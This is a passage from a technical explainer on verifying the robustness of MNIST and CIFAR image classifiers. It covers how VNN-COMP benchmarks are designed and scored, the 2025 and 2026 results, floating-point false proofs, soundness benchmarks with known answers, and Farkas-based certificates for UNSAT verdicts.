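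(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can make the smoothed classifier return the target. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations.

The usual certificate sets q to the runner-up's probability, which covers every wrong label. If σ = 0.5 and the noisy copies of a 7 are labelled 7 with probability 0.80, 9 with probability 0.15 and 3 with probability 0.01, the usual certificate covers L2 changes up to 0.47, while the certificate for target 3 covers changes up to 0.79. A targeted certificate is never smaller than the usual one if the probabilities are exact. In practice the program estimates them from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it can't replace an UNSAT verdict about the network inside it.

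Xin and colleagues compared their training method with Zhang and Evans's on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, penalising confusion between one pair of classes. The certified shares were close, at 93.5% and 92.4%, but Xin and colleagues' smoothed classifier labelled 80.9% of all test images correctly, compared with 61.2%. They also tested their method on photographs of skin lesions, weighting the error of reading a malignant lesion as benign ten times as heavily as the opposite error. It certified 34.4% of the images with penalised misreadings, compared with 21.7% for the best alternative.

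## How are MNIST verification benchmarks built and scored?

Proof rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different networks, values of ε and target labels. To rank verifiers, researchers therefore run them all on the same set of instances, called a benchmark. A typical benchmark has an MNIST classifier, 100 test images, one or two values of ε and a time limit. Its designers' choices can change the results as much as switching verifiers would.

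### What the designer chooses

Training probably affects verification time more than any other property of the network. Tjeng and colleagues verified two networks that differed only in training, and one took 39 times as long as the other. Most verifiers will therefore look fast on a benchmark of networks trained to be easy to verify.

The choice of ε determines how many instances are hard, since medium-sized balls are the hardest to verify. The images are usually a random sample from the test set, excluding any that the network misclassifies, because a verifier could "solve" those by returning the image unchanged as the witness.

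The benchmark designer also chooses whether each instance covers one wrong label or all nine. Suppose a verifier rules out eight wrong labels for a 7 but runs out of time on the ninth. It has solved 89% of the image's instances if the benchmark has a pairwise instance for each wrong label, but none if the benchmark has one untargeted instance per image. VNN-COMP, the yearly contest between verifiers, uses the untargeted form, so someone who wants to know whether the 7 can be misclassified as a 3 may still have to run the targeted query after a SAT verdict.

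The contest's organisers require the time limits of a benchmark's instances to add up to no more than six hours. Kaulen and colleagues explain that a designer can divide this into six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. Short limits favour verifiers that settle easy queries quickly, even if they make little progress afterwards, as Neurify did in the comparison with PEREGRiNN.

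### How filtering changes the share solved

Designers often remove instances that they consider too easy. Suppose that a network classifies 100 images of digits correctly, and that at some ε they fall into three groups:

- For 60 images, a quick pass of linear bounds proves robustness.
- For 20 images, PGD finds an adversarial image.
- For the other 20, neither works. Branching proves 8 of them robust and times out on 12.

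Verifier P runs an attack, then bounds, then branching. Verifier Q stops after the bounds. Their results depend on which images the designer keeps:

| Images kept | Number | Solved by P | Solved by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 88% | 80% |
| Without the attackable ones | 80 | 85% | 75% |
| Without the easy proofs | 40 | 70% | 50% |
| Without either | 20 | 40% | 0% |

The network and the verifiers are the same in every row, but branching seems hardly to matter in the first row alone, and Q seems useless in the last row alone. The last row also doesn't show how robust the network is overall, because P proves robustness for 68 of the 100 images but for only 8 of the 20 left after filtering.

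One of the α,β-CROWN team's contest benchmarks uses small vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. The team removed every image on which PGD succeeded in 1,000 restarts and every image that a basic CROWN-like method could easily verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 62.5% of the remaining instances. For a CIFAR-100 benchmark, the team removed only the images that plain CROWN could verify. It kept some attackable images, about 18% of the set, because they can expose unsound verifiers.

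A filter that removes those images leaves almost only UNSAT instances, so a program that always answered UNSAT without checking anything would nearly always be right. The α,β-CROWN team acknowledges that its transformer benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers for this reason. The other filter removes instances that CROWN can verify and some rivals perhaps can't, so it is more likely to shrink the team's lead than to enlarge it.

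### Three sources of MNIST instances

For several years the contest had a dedicated MNIST benchmark, mnist_fc. Its networks are fully connected, with 256 ReLUs per layer, and were trained in the ordinary way. Davis and colleagues found with Marabou that deeper networks of this kind are harder to verify. The contest's 2025 and 2026 lists no longer include mnist_fc as a separate benchmark, but they do include altered versions of some of its instances.

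Many papers instead take networks from the public collection of ERAN, an older verifier. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, lists those trained on MNIST. One network with six layers of 500 units comes in nine versions, one for each combination of three kinds of unit (ReLU, sigmoid, and the similarly smooth tanh) and three kinds of training (ordinary, on PGD examples at ε = 0.1, and on PGD examples at ε = 0.3). A medium-sized convolutional network comes in the same nine versions. Researchers can vary the training or the type of unit while keeping the network's shape fixed. But the networks alone don't make a benchmark, because two papers that use them may choose different images and values of ε.

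The third source is the CORA set, from the team at the Technical University of Munich that develops a verifier of the same name. Its networks have seven layers of 250 ReLUs. The team trained this network on MNIST, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on CIFAR-10, each time in three ways:

- Standard training uses the images alone.
- Interval training minimises a worst-case loss that comes from interval arithmetic.
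- Set-based training sends whole sets of inputs through the network, enclosed in shapes called zonotopes, which are usually tighter than intervals.

The set has nine networks, three of them for MNIST. In 2026 it had 180 instances and a total time limit of 1.5 hours, an average of 30 seconds per instance. The team chose short limits to encourage fast verification.

### Points in the contest

A correct verdict in VNN-COMP earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a witness, and a wrong one loses 150. Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" score zero. Faster verdicts earn no bonus.

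With these numbers, guessing gains points on average if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. In the made-up set, 20 images pass both filters, and verifier P scores 80 points for its eight proofs. If all 20 images are robust, a program that always answers UNSAT scores 200. If one of them has an adversarial image and another entrant finds it, the program still scores 40. The penalty deters guessing only if the benchmark contains enough instances with adversarial images that entrants can find.

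The organisers then normalise the scores on each benchmark. The tool with the most points gets 100, and each other tool gets its points as a percentage of the top tool's. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, however many instances it has. In 2025, a correct verdict was worth 8.3 points in the final total on a control benchmark with 12 instances and 0.09 points on a text benchmark with 1,080.

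A tool with negative points on a benchmark scores zero there, so once it has lost all its points, further mistakes don't lower its score. The verifier CORA gave 11 correct verdicts and one wrong one on the control benchmark, which left it with −40 points and a score of zero. SobolBox gave 33 wrong verdicts on another benchmark and finished with −4,850 points, which also counted as zero.

Normalisation also makes each tool's score depend on the other tools' results. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN scored 67.9 because another verifier, NNV, had more points. Under a slightly more lenient check of witnesses, 19 of NNV's verdicts counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. α,β-CROWN's score rose to 100, although its verdicts had not changed.

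Other rules limit what teams can tune. VNN-COMP asks anyone proposing a benchmark to include a script that draws the instances from a random seed. Teams choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final instances, so they can adapt a tool to a network but not to particular images. They also choose between machines of equal cost, one of which has 64 processor cores and no graphics card. The organisers measure each tool's start-up time, which ranged from 0.9 to 14.2 seconds in 2025, and adjust the time limits for it. Without this adjustment, the slowest tool to start would lose almost half of a 30-second limit.

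The teams vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the teams form the regular track, and the rest form an extended track.

### Results in 2025

The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025, so the highest possible total was 1,600. The table shows the totals and the results on the CORA set:

| Place | Verifier | Total | Proofs (CORA set) | Witnesses (CORA set) | Score (CORA set) |
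|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 22 | 131 | 100 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 21 | 131 | 99.3 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 20 | 128 | 96.7 |
| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 19 | 124 | 93.5 |
| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 19 | 57 | 49.7 |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 19 | 4 | 15.0 |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | – | – | – |

The six verifiers that entered the CORA set found almost the same number of proofs, so nearly all of the difference in their scores comes from witnesses. An attack that found the same 131 witnesses as the winner but proved nothing would have scored 86, far ahead of two complete verifiers. So although its designers wanted to measure fast verification, the set mostly measures how well each tool finds witnesses. The totals combine the three image collections, so they don't show how many of the witnesses are altered MNIST digits.

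The overall ranking also depends on how many benchmarks a tool can handle, since a tool gets nothing for a benchmark it doesn't enter. nnenum entered 11 benchmarks and averaged 67 points on them. NNV entered 15, averaged 53, and finished one place higher. (Under the more lenient check of witnesses, the two swap places.)

Only three of the 25 benchmarks across both tracks involve MNIST classifiers: the CORA set, the set with the altered mnist_fc instances, and a benchmark on realistic distortions of digits.

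### Results in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 contest, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. According to Ladner and colleagues, the two tracks had grown to 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. For earlier places, the table draws on Kaulen and colleagues and on Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*:

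| Verifier | 2024 (8 tools) | 2025 (7 tools) | 2026 (13 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| vibecheck | – | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Bright | – | – | 7 |
| n2v | – | – | 8 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 9 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | – | 7 | 12 |
| Agate | – | – | 13 |
| Marabou | 3 | – | – |
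| NeVer2 | 6 | – | – |

Only first place has been stable. NeuralSAT, for example, rose from last to second in a year. Such jumps can come from better algorithms, but also from different benchmarks, different rivals or bug fixes. Agate's developer blames its last place partly on a late bug that spoiled its witnesses.

The runner-up, vibecheck, was a new verifier that a team at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. The university's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh. These rankings exaggerate the difference in quality, because vibecheck entered every benchmark and used a graphics card, while nnenum entered twelve and ran only on CPU cores.

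SuperSimple works like Verifier Q in the made-up example. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never branches. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered it as a baseline. If it solves nearly every instance of a benchmark, that benchmark can no longer separate good verifiers from simple ones. SuperSimple finished ahead of four other tools, including at least one complete verifier, nnenum.

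### Making old instances harder

Old benchmarks lose their value once most verifiers can solve them. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University wrote Relusplitter to make existing benchmarks harder without changing the correct answers. It rewrites an instance's network into an equivalent one with more unstable ReLUs and leaves the property file unchanged.

The toy network shows one way to do this. At ε = 0.08, the input of its first hidden unit, z = x₁ − x₂, lies between 0.04 and 0.36, so this unit is always on. For every number z,

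z = max(0, z − 0.2) − max(0, 0.2 − z) + 0.2.

Suppose we compute z in this roundabout way and then apply the original ReLU. Every image gets the same logits as before. But both new ReLUs switch within the ball, so the network now has three unstable units instead of one.

In the pairwise query for B, the original network needed one split, on h₂, which raised the lower bound on A − B to 0.04 in both cases. In the rewritten network, the case with h₂ on has a lower bound of only −0.04. The linear relaxation allows max(0, 0.2 − z) to be 0.08 at z = 0.2, where its true value is 0, and this lowers A by 0.08. The verifier has to split on that unit too, which raises the bound back to 0.04. One extra split adds little computation, but if a rewritten network has hundreds of new unstable units, the number of cases can grow exponentially.

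The contest's version contains instances from four older benchmarks, including mnist_fc, and rewritten versions of those instances. Rewritten instances get three times the usual time limit. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 instances, PyRAT 77, nnenum 24, CORA 6 and NNV 4. On the CORA set, PyRAT had been only five instances behind α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT, which comes from the same university as Relusplitter, did not enter this benchmark.

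These totals mix originals with rewritten instances and digits with other inputs, so they can't show how much the rewriting slows a verifier down. Measuring that would require comparing each verifier's times on an original and on its rewritten versions. The 2026 set's 104 networks and 120 instances are consistent with 20 originals on four networks plus five rewritten versions of each original, which would suit this comparison well.

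Another weakness of the method is that developers could program a verifier to recognise and undo the rewritten pattern, which would improve its results on this benchmark but not on ordinary networks.

### Is there a best verifier?

König found that most papers comparing verifiers use few benchmarks, often made to test the paper's own method, and rarely explain their choice of rival verifiers. As a result, researchers have claimed that several different verifiers are the best without anyone having compared them directly. In work on robustness around a given image, the benchmarks are usually MNIST or CIFAR-10 classifiers. König collected 79 networks from this literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10.

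König ran eight complete verifiers on these networks, with 100 images per network. The runs took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. The main analysis uses ε = 0.012, or about three grey levels. König left all verifiers at their default settings because ordinary users rarely know how to tune them. In VNN-COMP, by contrast, the developers tune their own tools.

A count of solved instances doesn't show whether two verifiers solve the same ones, so König uses two further measures. The marginal contribution of a verifier is the number of instances that only it solves. The Shapley value divides the credit for each instance equally among all the verifiers that solve it. Here is a made-up example with 100 instances, in which X solves everything that Y solves:

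| Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 2 | 35.2 |
| Y | 78 | 0 | 33.2 |
| Z | 50 | 15 | 26.7 |

Z would come last in a contest. But someone who already has X gains 15 instances by adding Z and none by adding Y.

König concludes that the leading verifiers complement one another strongly and that none consistently outperforms the rest. The 2022 contest results show the same pattern. On fully connected networks, nnenum and PEREGRiNN both did well, but each solved many instances that the other did not.

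The MNIST results also show how much depends on the type of unit. Each cell gives the number of instances that at least one suitable verifier solved, with the number of suitable verifiers in brackets:

| Units | Instances | On processor cores | On a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2,500 | 1,913 (5) | 2,308 (3) |
| ReLU with max-pooling | 400 | 5 (1) | 128 (3) |
| Sigmoid | 600 | 581 (2) | 307 (2) |
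| Tanh | 600 | 556 (1) | 319 (2) |

The GPU verifiers did better on ReLU networks and worse on smooth ones. On the tanh networks, VeriNet, a CPU verifier, solved 556 instances, while α,β-CROWN and another GPU verifier together solved 319. Brix and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team has since improved its branching on smooth units, so this result may be out of date.

On the ReLU networks, at least one of the five CPU verifiers solved 1,913 instances, but all five solved only 42 of them. This small overlap is weak evidence that the verifiers complement one another, since a single poor verifier could cause it. The marginal contributions and Shapley values are better evidence.

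Hardware differences also make verifiers harder to rank. A GPU verifier uses the whole card for one query, whereas a CPU verifier can run a separate query on every core. The GPU may be the better choice for one urgent query, but a machine with many cores may settle more queries per dollar when there are thousands to run.

A verifier can therefore be called the best only for particular networks, values of ε, time limits, settings and hardware. α,β-CROWN's three wins are good evidence that it is the best tool to try first on a new ReLU network. But if it runs out of time on a particular image of a 7, a verifier ranked much lower may still find the proof or the witness.

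## Can a verifier's answer be wrong?

Both SAT and UNSAT verdicts can be wrong, but only SAT is easy to check. If the witness lies in the ball and the network labels it 3, the verdict is right, whatever bugs the verifier has. UNSAT has no such check. The verifier may have searched thousands of cases, and one invalid bound is enough to make it discard the case that contains the adversarial image.

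Such a mistake can go unnoticed for a while. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a case from the 2023 contest in which Marabou returned proofs for every instance of a benchmark of small vision transformers. No entrant had found a counterexample, so nothing contradicted the proofs. They later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

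### Rounding near a tie

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format), and they round after every operation. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions.

Take a machine that keeps three significant digits. The logit for 7 is the sum of 1.00 and four terms of 0.004, and the logit for 3 is 1.01.

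| Order of addition | What happens | Logit for 7 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | no rounding | 1.016 | 7 |
| Large term first | 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, four times | 1.00 | 3 |
| Small terms first | the four small terms make 0.016, and 1.016 rounds to 1.02 | 1.02 | 7 |

A verifier that reasons about real numbers would correctly prove that 7 leads by 0.006, but one of the two machines would still return 3. The order of addition depends on the hardware and the software library. A graphics processor, for instance, splits a long sum into parts and adds the parts in parallel. With seven digits of precision instead of three, the order can change the answer only when the lead is tiny, often around a millionth.

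Verifiers also round, and their solvers tolerate small violations. By default, Gurobi accepts a solution that misses a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, or in which a binary variable is up to 10⁻⁵ away from a whole number. In the MILP model of a ReLU, the constraint y ≤ u·a should force the output y to zero when a = 0. If u is 100 and a is 0.00001, the solver treats the unit as off but allows an output of 0.001. These tolerances add solutions that the network doesn't have, so they tend to produce false SAT verdicts, which can be exposed by running the network on the witness. Rounding a bound in the wrong direction can remove real images from the model and produce a false UNSAT verdict, which is much harder to notice.

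### False proofs on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false proofs deliberately. They trained one convolutional network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, both with the small architecture of Xiao and colleagues. MIPVerify proved robustness for 94.63% of the MNIST images at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255. Jia and Rinard then sampled 32 of the proved images from each dataset and treated each one as follows:

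1. Dim the image by multiplying all its pixels by the same factor. Search for two factors less than 10⁻⁷ apart such that MIPVerify proves robustness for one and not for the other. Keep the image with the proof.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the ball around it on which the true label's lead is smallest. That lead should be barely above zero.
3. Change small patches of this second image at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and keep any change that shrinks the lead. Repeat up to 1,000 times without leaving the ball.

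In exact arithmetic, changes this small would move the logits smoothly. In the real programs the logits jumped about irregularly, even when no ReLU switched, and some of the jumps took the lead below zero. Jia and Rinard tested five ways in which the software library PyTorch can compute a convolution. The table gives the number of starting images, out of 32, for which they found an adversarial image that MIPVerify had "proved" not to exist:

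| How PyTorch computes the convolution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. In total, the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. In 18 of them, the third step wasn't necessary because the program already mislabelled the image from step 2.

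This number doesn't measure the error rate for ordinary digits, because the first step moves every image to the edge of what MIPVerify can prove. Few natural 7s will lie that close, but an attacker who can choose the starting image can put it there. The number also doesn't show that the other 238 proofs were right. Many of those attempts failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before narrowing down the smallest lead.

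Looser verifiers were safer here. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones, so it produced no proofs about the dimmed images that rounding could invalidate. To make CROWN give a wrong answer, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well. Its last hidden unit gives one logit, and the other logit is fixed at 10⁻⁷. They set the unit's bias so that its input only just reaches zero at its highest point in the ball. CROWN's result was that the unit is always off and the fixed logit is always larger. But verifiers usually merge layers whose ReLUs are always on into a single layer with new weights, while the deployed program computes the layers one after another and rounds differently. Jia and Rinard found allowed inputs that changed the prediction in all five implementations. Extra layers can scale the outputs up to an ordinary range, which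 makes the network look less suspicious. This attack matters to anyone who relies on a verifier's report when accepting networks from strangers.

### Possible remedies

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying slightly more than necessary, such as proving robustness at ε = 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify rounding errors by any factor. The precaution probably does help with an honestly trained network. The largest lead that their random changes overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, and a required lead of 0.01 would have excluded every image they used. However, they observed this on only two networks, and nobody has proved it for others.

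Jia and Rinard discuss three stricter remedies. One is for the verifier to solve the MILP in exact fractions. This would probably be slow, and the program that computes the bounds for the model would also have to be exact. The proof would also hold only for a deployed network that computes exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supports exact computation.

Alternatively, the verifier could round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and add an allowance for the deployed network's rounding. Some incomplete verifiers did this in 2020 for sums of products computed in the straightforward way. Such a proof may not hold if the deployed program uses the Winograd method or 16-bit numbers, so Jia and Rinard want developers to state which implementations their proofs cover.

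The third remedy is to change the network. If all hidden values are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If no implementation's error exceeds E and s₀s₁ is larger than 2E, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact value. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/32, the multiples are 1/1,024 apart, so rounding removes any error below 0.00048 and the order of addition no longer affects the result. Binarised networks are the extreme case of this approach and are less accurate, as described earlier.

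The developers of PyRAT, a 2025 contest entrant, say that their bounds allow for floating-point rounding. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that such claims usually cover less than users need. A verifier's bounds may contain the output that exact arithmetic would give but not the rounded output of the deployed network. The researchers built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

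### Who is right when verifiers disagree?

Kaulen and colleagues explain that in VNN-COMP 2025, if one tool reported a violation (SAT) and another reported none (UNSAT), the first tool had the burden of proof. The organisers ran its witness through onnxruntime, a standard program for running ONNX networks, and counted the SAT verdict as correct only if the witness violated the property there. Tools were supposed to submit the network's output along with the input, but some outputs were missing or differed from onnxruntime's, so the organisers used only the inputs.

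Under the rules in the contest's 2025 report, one valid witness overrides any number of UNSAT verdicts. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) cite that report for their claim that the contest uses majority voting when verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerances, but the report doesn't describe a vote. Their description might fit a contest before 2022, when the organisers introduced a standard format for witnesses.

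Their other criticism holds for 2025, when an UNSAT verdict counted as correct if nobody submitted a valid witness. This rule seems to have applied even to benchmarks with known answers, because the organisers list using those answers as an idea for future contests. A verifier could therefore earn points for a false proof, even on a benchmark designed to catch such errors.

The witness check had a problem of its own. For the first time, the organisers noticed witnesses that violated the property on one machine and not on another. They scored the contest twice, once with no tolerance, which decided the official ranking, and once accepting witnesses that missed the violation by up to 10⁻⁶. These are the numbers of incorrect results in the regular track, including SAT verdicts without a valid witness:

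| Verifier | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

For each tool, the number of accepted UNSAT verdicts falls by exactly as much as the number of errors rises, so the additional errors are all UNSAT verdicts that the more lenient check overturned. Some of those verdicts may be right. If a witness misses the violation by less than a millionth, the network may satisfy the property in exact arithmetic, and on some machines but not on others. SobolBox samples inputs and doesn't prove anything, and its developer describes its UNSAT verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

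### Hiding a counterexample on purpose

Comparing verifiers with one another doesn't reveal an error if they all miss the same witness, so several teams have built instances whose answers they know in advance.

For their benchmark SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues train networks with known adversarial inputs. The inputs and labels are random, so the networks classify nothing meaningful. For each chosen input, they pick a random point in its ball and a wrong label for that point. One part of the training loss pushes the network to give the point its wrong label, and the other trains on adversarial inputs found by PGD so that the rest of the ball keeps the right label. A verifier's preliminary attack should then find nothing, so the verifier has to use its proof methods. If it returns UNSAT, it has a bug (or a rounding problem), because running the network on the hidden point produces the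 wrong label.

The two parts work against each other. An ordinary classification loss would keep increasing the wrong label's lead at the hidden point, which would make the point easier for an attack to find. Zhou and colleagues use a loss that stops increasing the lead once it reaches a set amount. They also train on the adversarial inputs from several recent rounds, because training only on the latest ones tended to bring back earlier errors.

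The first version of SoundnessBench has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks with smooth units. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Some of SoundnessBench's developers also work on α,β-CROWN, so they found errors in their own verifier. The first version also includes instances without a hidden counterexample, so developers can't assume that every answer is SAT. In the 2025 contest version every answer is SAT, and developers can read this in the public description. That version can still catch accidental bugs, but a developer could program a tool never to return UNSAT on it.

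### Formulas with known answers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU from logical formulas instead. It contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, each translated into a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. When every input is 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the formula. The second output is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The query requires the first output to be at least 1 and the second to be at most 0. Without the second condition, fractional inputs could satisfy the query even when the formula is unsatisfiable, which was the flaw in the original NP-completeness proof for ReLU networks.

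SAT ReLU can expose false verdicts of both kinds, while the contest's SoundnessBench can expose only false proofs. But SAT ReLU's formula networks have no convolutions and don't resemble trained classifiers, so passing it is weak evidence that a verifier's code is correct where a digit classifier would use it and these networks wouldn't.

### Robust by construction

VeriStress-GT, which Troxell and colleagues published in May 2026, mostly covers the opposite case from SoundnessBench. Its networks are robust for a known reason, but a verifier may have trouble proving it.

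One construction uses pairs of ReLUs with inputs γ + s and γ − s, where s depends on the image. If γ = 0.1 and s ranges from −1 to 1, either input can fall to −0.9, so both ReLUs are unstable. But the two inputs always add to 0.2, so the larger one is never below 0.1. The true label's logit is the larger input from whichever pair makes it smallest, and the other logits are zero. The true label therefore always has the highest logit, but a verifier that bounds each unit separately fails to prove this. PyRAT proved all 14 instances of this type and α,β-CROWN 13, while NeuralSAT proved 6, Marabou 2 and nnenum none.

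Another construction takes a randomly generated ReLU network and computes its exact robustness radius. For each wrong label k, a MILP finds the smallest L-infinity change that lets k match the true label, and the radius r* is the smallest of these distances. In the two-pixel network from earlier, the MILPs would give 0.10 for B and 0.025 for C, so r* = 0.025. Any ε below r* gives a robust instance, and choosing ε just below it gives one with almost nothing to spare. (The pairwise condition is enough here, because the question is untargeted.)

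Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, all robust, with ten minutes per instance on ordinary processor cores:

| Verifier | Correct proofs | False SAT | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

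They blame many of the eight false verdicts on numerical tolerances. For example, several verifiers returned SAT when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius. Running the witness through the network would probably have caught these errors. Missing answers were far more common than wrong ones, and the same was true of real digits. On 90 instances from mnist_fc, the contest's older MNIST benchmark, the five tools solved between 35 and 47 within six minutes each.

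A more serious error appeared when Troxell and colleagues set ε slightly above the exact radius, so that an adversarial input had to exist. One popular verifier, which they don't name, sometimes returned UNSAT. The bug was in a step that uses a MILP solver before the main search. For an untargeted query about a 7, this step checks the nine wrong labels one by one. It should return SAT if any of them is reachable, but it returned the result for the last label it checked. If 3 was reachable and 9, checked last, was not, the verifier wrongly reported that the network was robust for that query. The bug would not have affected a query with 3 as its only target. The developers have since fixed it.

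Some of the known answers in VeriStress-GT are less certain than others. For 53 of the 225 instances, the answer depends on numerical computation, although Troxell and colleagues describe every instance as having an analytic proof. In 31 of these, a MILP solver computed the radius, and the solver's numerical tolerance matters when ε is 0.9999 times the radius. The other 22 use polynomial networks, for which a gradient-based search from 50 random starting points checks that no decision boundary crosses the ball. Such a search can miss a crossing, just as a PGD attack can miss an adversarial example.

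### Certificates for UNSAT

Testing a verifier on problems with known answers helps find bugs, but it can't confirm the verifier's verdict on a new image of a 7. For that verdict, the verifier can produce a certificate, which records its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check.

Certificates for ReLU networks rely on Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities from 1902. It says that the inequalities Ax ≤ b have no solution exactly when there are multipliers y ≥ 0 with

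yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

If we multiply each inequality by its multiplier and add the results, the unknowns cancel, leaving the inequality that 0 is at most some negative number. A solver may take a long time to find the multipliers, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

In the two-pixel network at ε = 0.08, the pairwise query for B needed one split, on the second hidden unit. The ball gives x₁ ≥ 0.52 and x₂ ≤ 0.48. Logit A is at least x₁ − x₂, whatever the state of the first unit. The whole certificate fits in a small table:

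| Case | Inequality | Source | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second unit off | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | B matches A | 1 |
| Second unit off | −x₁ ≤ −0.52 | ball | 1 |
| Second unit off | x₂ ≤ 0.48 | ball | 1 |
| Second unit on | −2x₂ ≤ −1 | B matches A | 1 |
| Second unit on | x₂ ≤ 0.48 | ball | 2 |

In each case the weighted sum is 0 ≤ −0.04, which is false, so B can't match A.

The multipliers don't have to be exact. If a solver's rounding turned the 2 into 1.999, the sum in the second case would be −0.001x₂ ≤ −0.04048. Although x₂ no longer cancels, it is at most 0.48, so the left side is at least −0.00048 and the inequality is still impossible.

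Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Marabou records its search as a tree. Each branching point is a split on a ReLU, and each branch ends in a set of multipliers like those above. The certificate lists nonlinear deductions, such as "this unit's output is above zero, so the unit is on", as lemmas, with multipliers that justify the bound each one starts from. An independent checker confirms that the branches at each split cover both states of the unit, rechecks the lemmas and adds up the inequalities at the end of each branch. The check doesn't depend on why Marabou chose a split or how it found a multiplier, so a bug in the search would show up as a certificate that fails the check.

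Isac and colleagues tested Marabou's proof production on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Marabou produced valid proofs in almost all cases, with little extra running time. This may not hold for larger image classifiers, because the proof grows with the number of branches.

The checker can also have bugs, and Marabou's first checker was written in C++ with floating-point arithmetic. Remi Desmartin and colleagues have since written a checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and used the prover to show that the checker accepts only valid certificates. The NeuralSAT team published its own method in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025). *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, by Yizhak Elboher and colleagues (2025), covers verifiers that, like CNN-ABS, first work on a simplified network. Their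 proof combines a proof about the simplified network with a proof that the result carries over to the original. Kaulen and colleagues name certificates for UNSAT verdicts as a long-term requirement for the contest, but in 2025 tools could still enter without them.

Even a perfect certificate describes the network in exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its calculations. In the toy example, A leads B by at least 0.04 throughout the ball, so the proof also covers any deployed version in which rounding moves each logit by less than 0.02. For one of Jia and Rinard's dimmed digits, the smallest lead is close to zero, so rounding could make the deployed network mislabel an image in the ball even if the certificate passed every check.

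## What does a proof about MNIST show about other classifiers?

An UNSAT verdict for an image of a 7 covers only one network and one ball of images around that 7. It implies nothing about any other classifier, even one with the same layers but different weights. Lessons about methods may still carry over from work on digits, such as which verifiers finish, which kinds of training make proofs easier and which defences hold up. Researchers disagree about how far these lessons apply to harder images.

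### Why digits tolerate large changes

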